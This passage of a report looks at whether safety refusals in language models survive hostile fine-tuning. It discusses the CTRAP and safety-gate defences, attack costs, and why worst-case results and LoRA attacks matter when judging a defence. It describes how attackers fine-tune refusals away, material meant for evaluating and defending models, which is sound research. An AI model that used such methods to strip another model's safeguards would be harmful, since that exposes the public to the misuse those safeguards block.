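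CTRAP's trap stayed inactive in tests on harmless data, but these tests were easier, covering film reviews, news topics and school mathematics. When harmless and harmful data were mixed, the trap began to activate gradually, so a customer who had overlooked some harmful examples might end up with a worse model and no obvious explanation. On its hardest dataset, the Unidirectional Safety Gate blocked 21 percent of safe examples for Qwen3-14B and 31 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. Here too, a user would see only that the model had learned less than expected.

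### What a fair durability test must report

A claim that refusal survives fine-tuning needs stated limits, such as who controls the training and which changes to the model count. Tests should report curves of harmfulness throughout training, along with the number of steps, distinct examples and passes through the data. Zloczower and colleagues recommend such curves and point to a standard check from research on adversarial attacks, doubling the attacker's effort to see whether the result changes. Steps can also be converted into money, and the forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* estimates that the 10,000-step attack in *Deep Ignorance* cost about $200. Its author knew of no rigorous study of how such costs grow with model size.

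The test should cover several learning rates and optimisers, both LoRA and full-weight training, and repeated runs with different random seeds. It should also report the worst result, because an attacker needs only one success. If an attack works one time in five, someone who tries it five times has a 67 percent chance of succeeding at least once. An average can hide the attacks that work. Suppose 26 attacks leave a model at 25 percent accuracy, which is no better than guessing, and two bring it to 60 percent. The average is 27.5 percent, which makes the defence look sound. TAR's original summary averaged over 28 attacks, only two of which used LoRA, although LoRA largely broke the defence.

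Developers need to report every harmfulness figure alongside the model's ability on a wide range of tasks and the results of the same attack on an undefended model. They should also report what happens when people fine-tune the model on harmless data, including data on sensitive subjects, and whether the model withstands attacks that involve no training.

Relearning curves can help show why a defence held or failed. As in the unlearning experiments, they need a baseline from a model that never had the ability. If the defended model relearns the ability as slowly as the baseline model learns it, it is more plausible that the defence removed the ability, provided the defended model can still learn harmless material normally.
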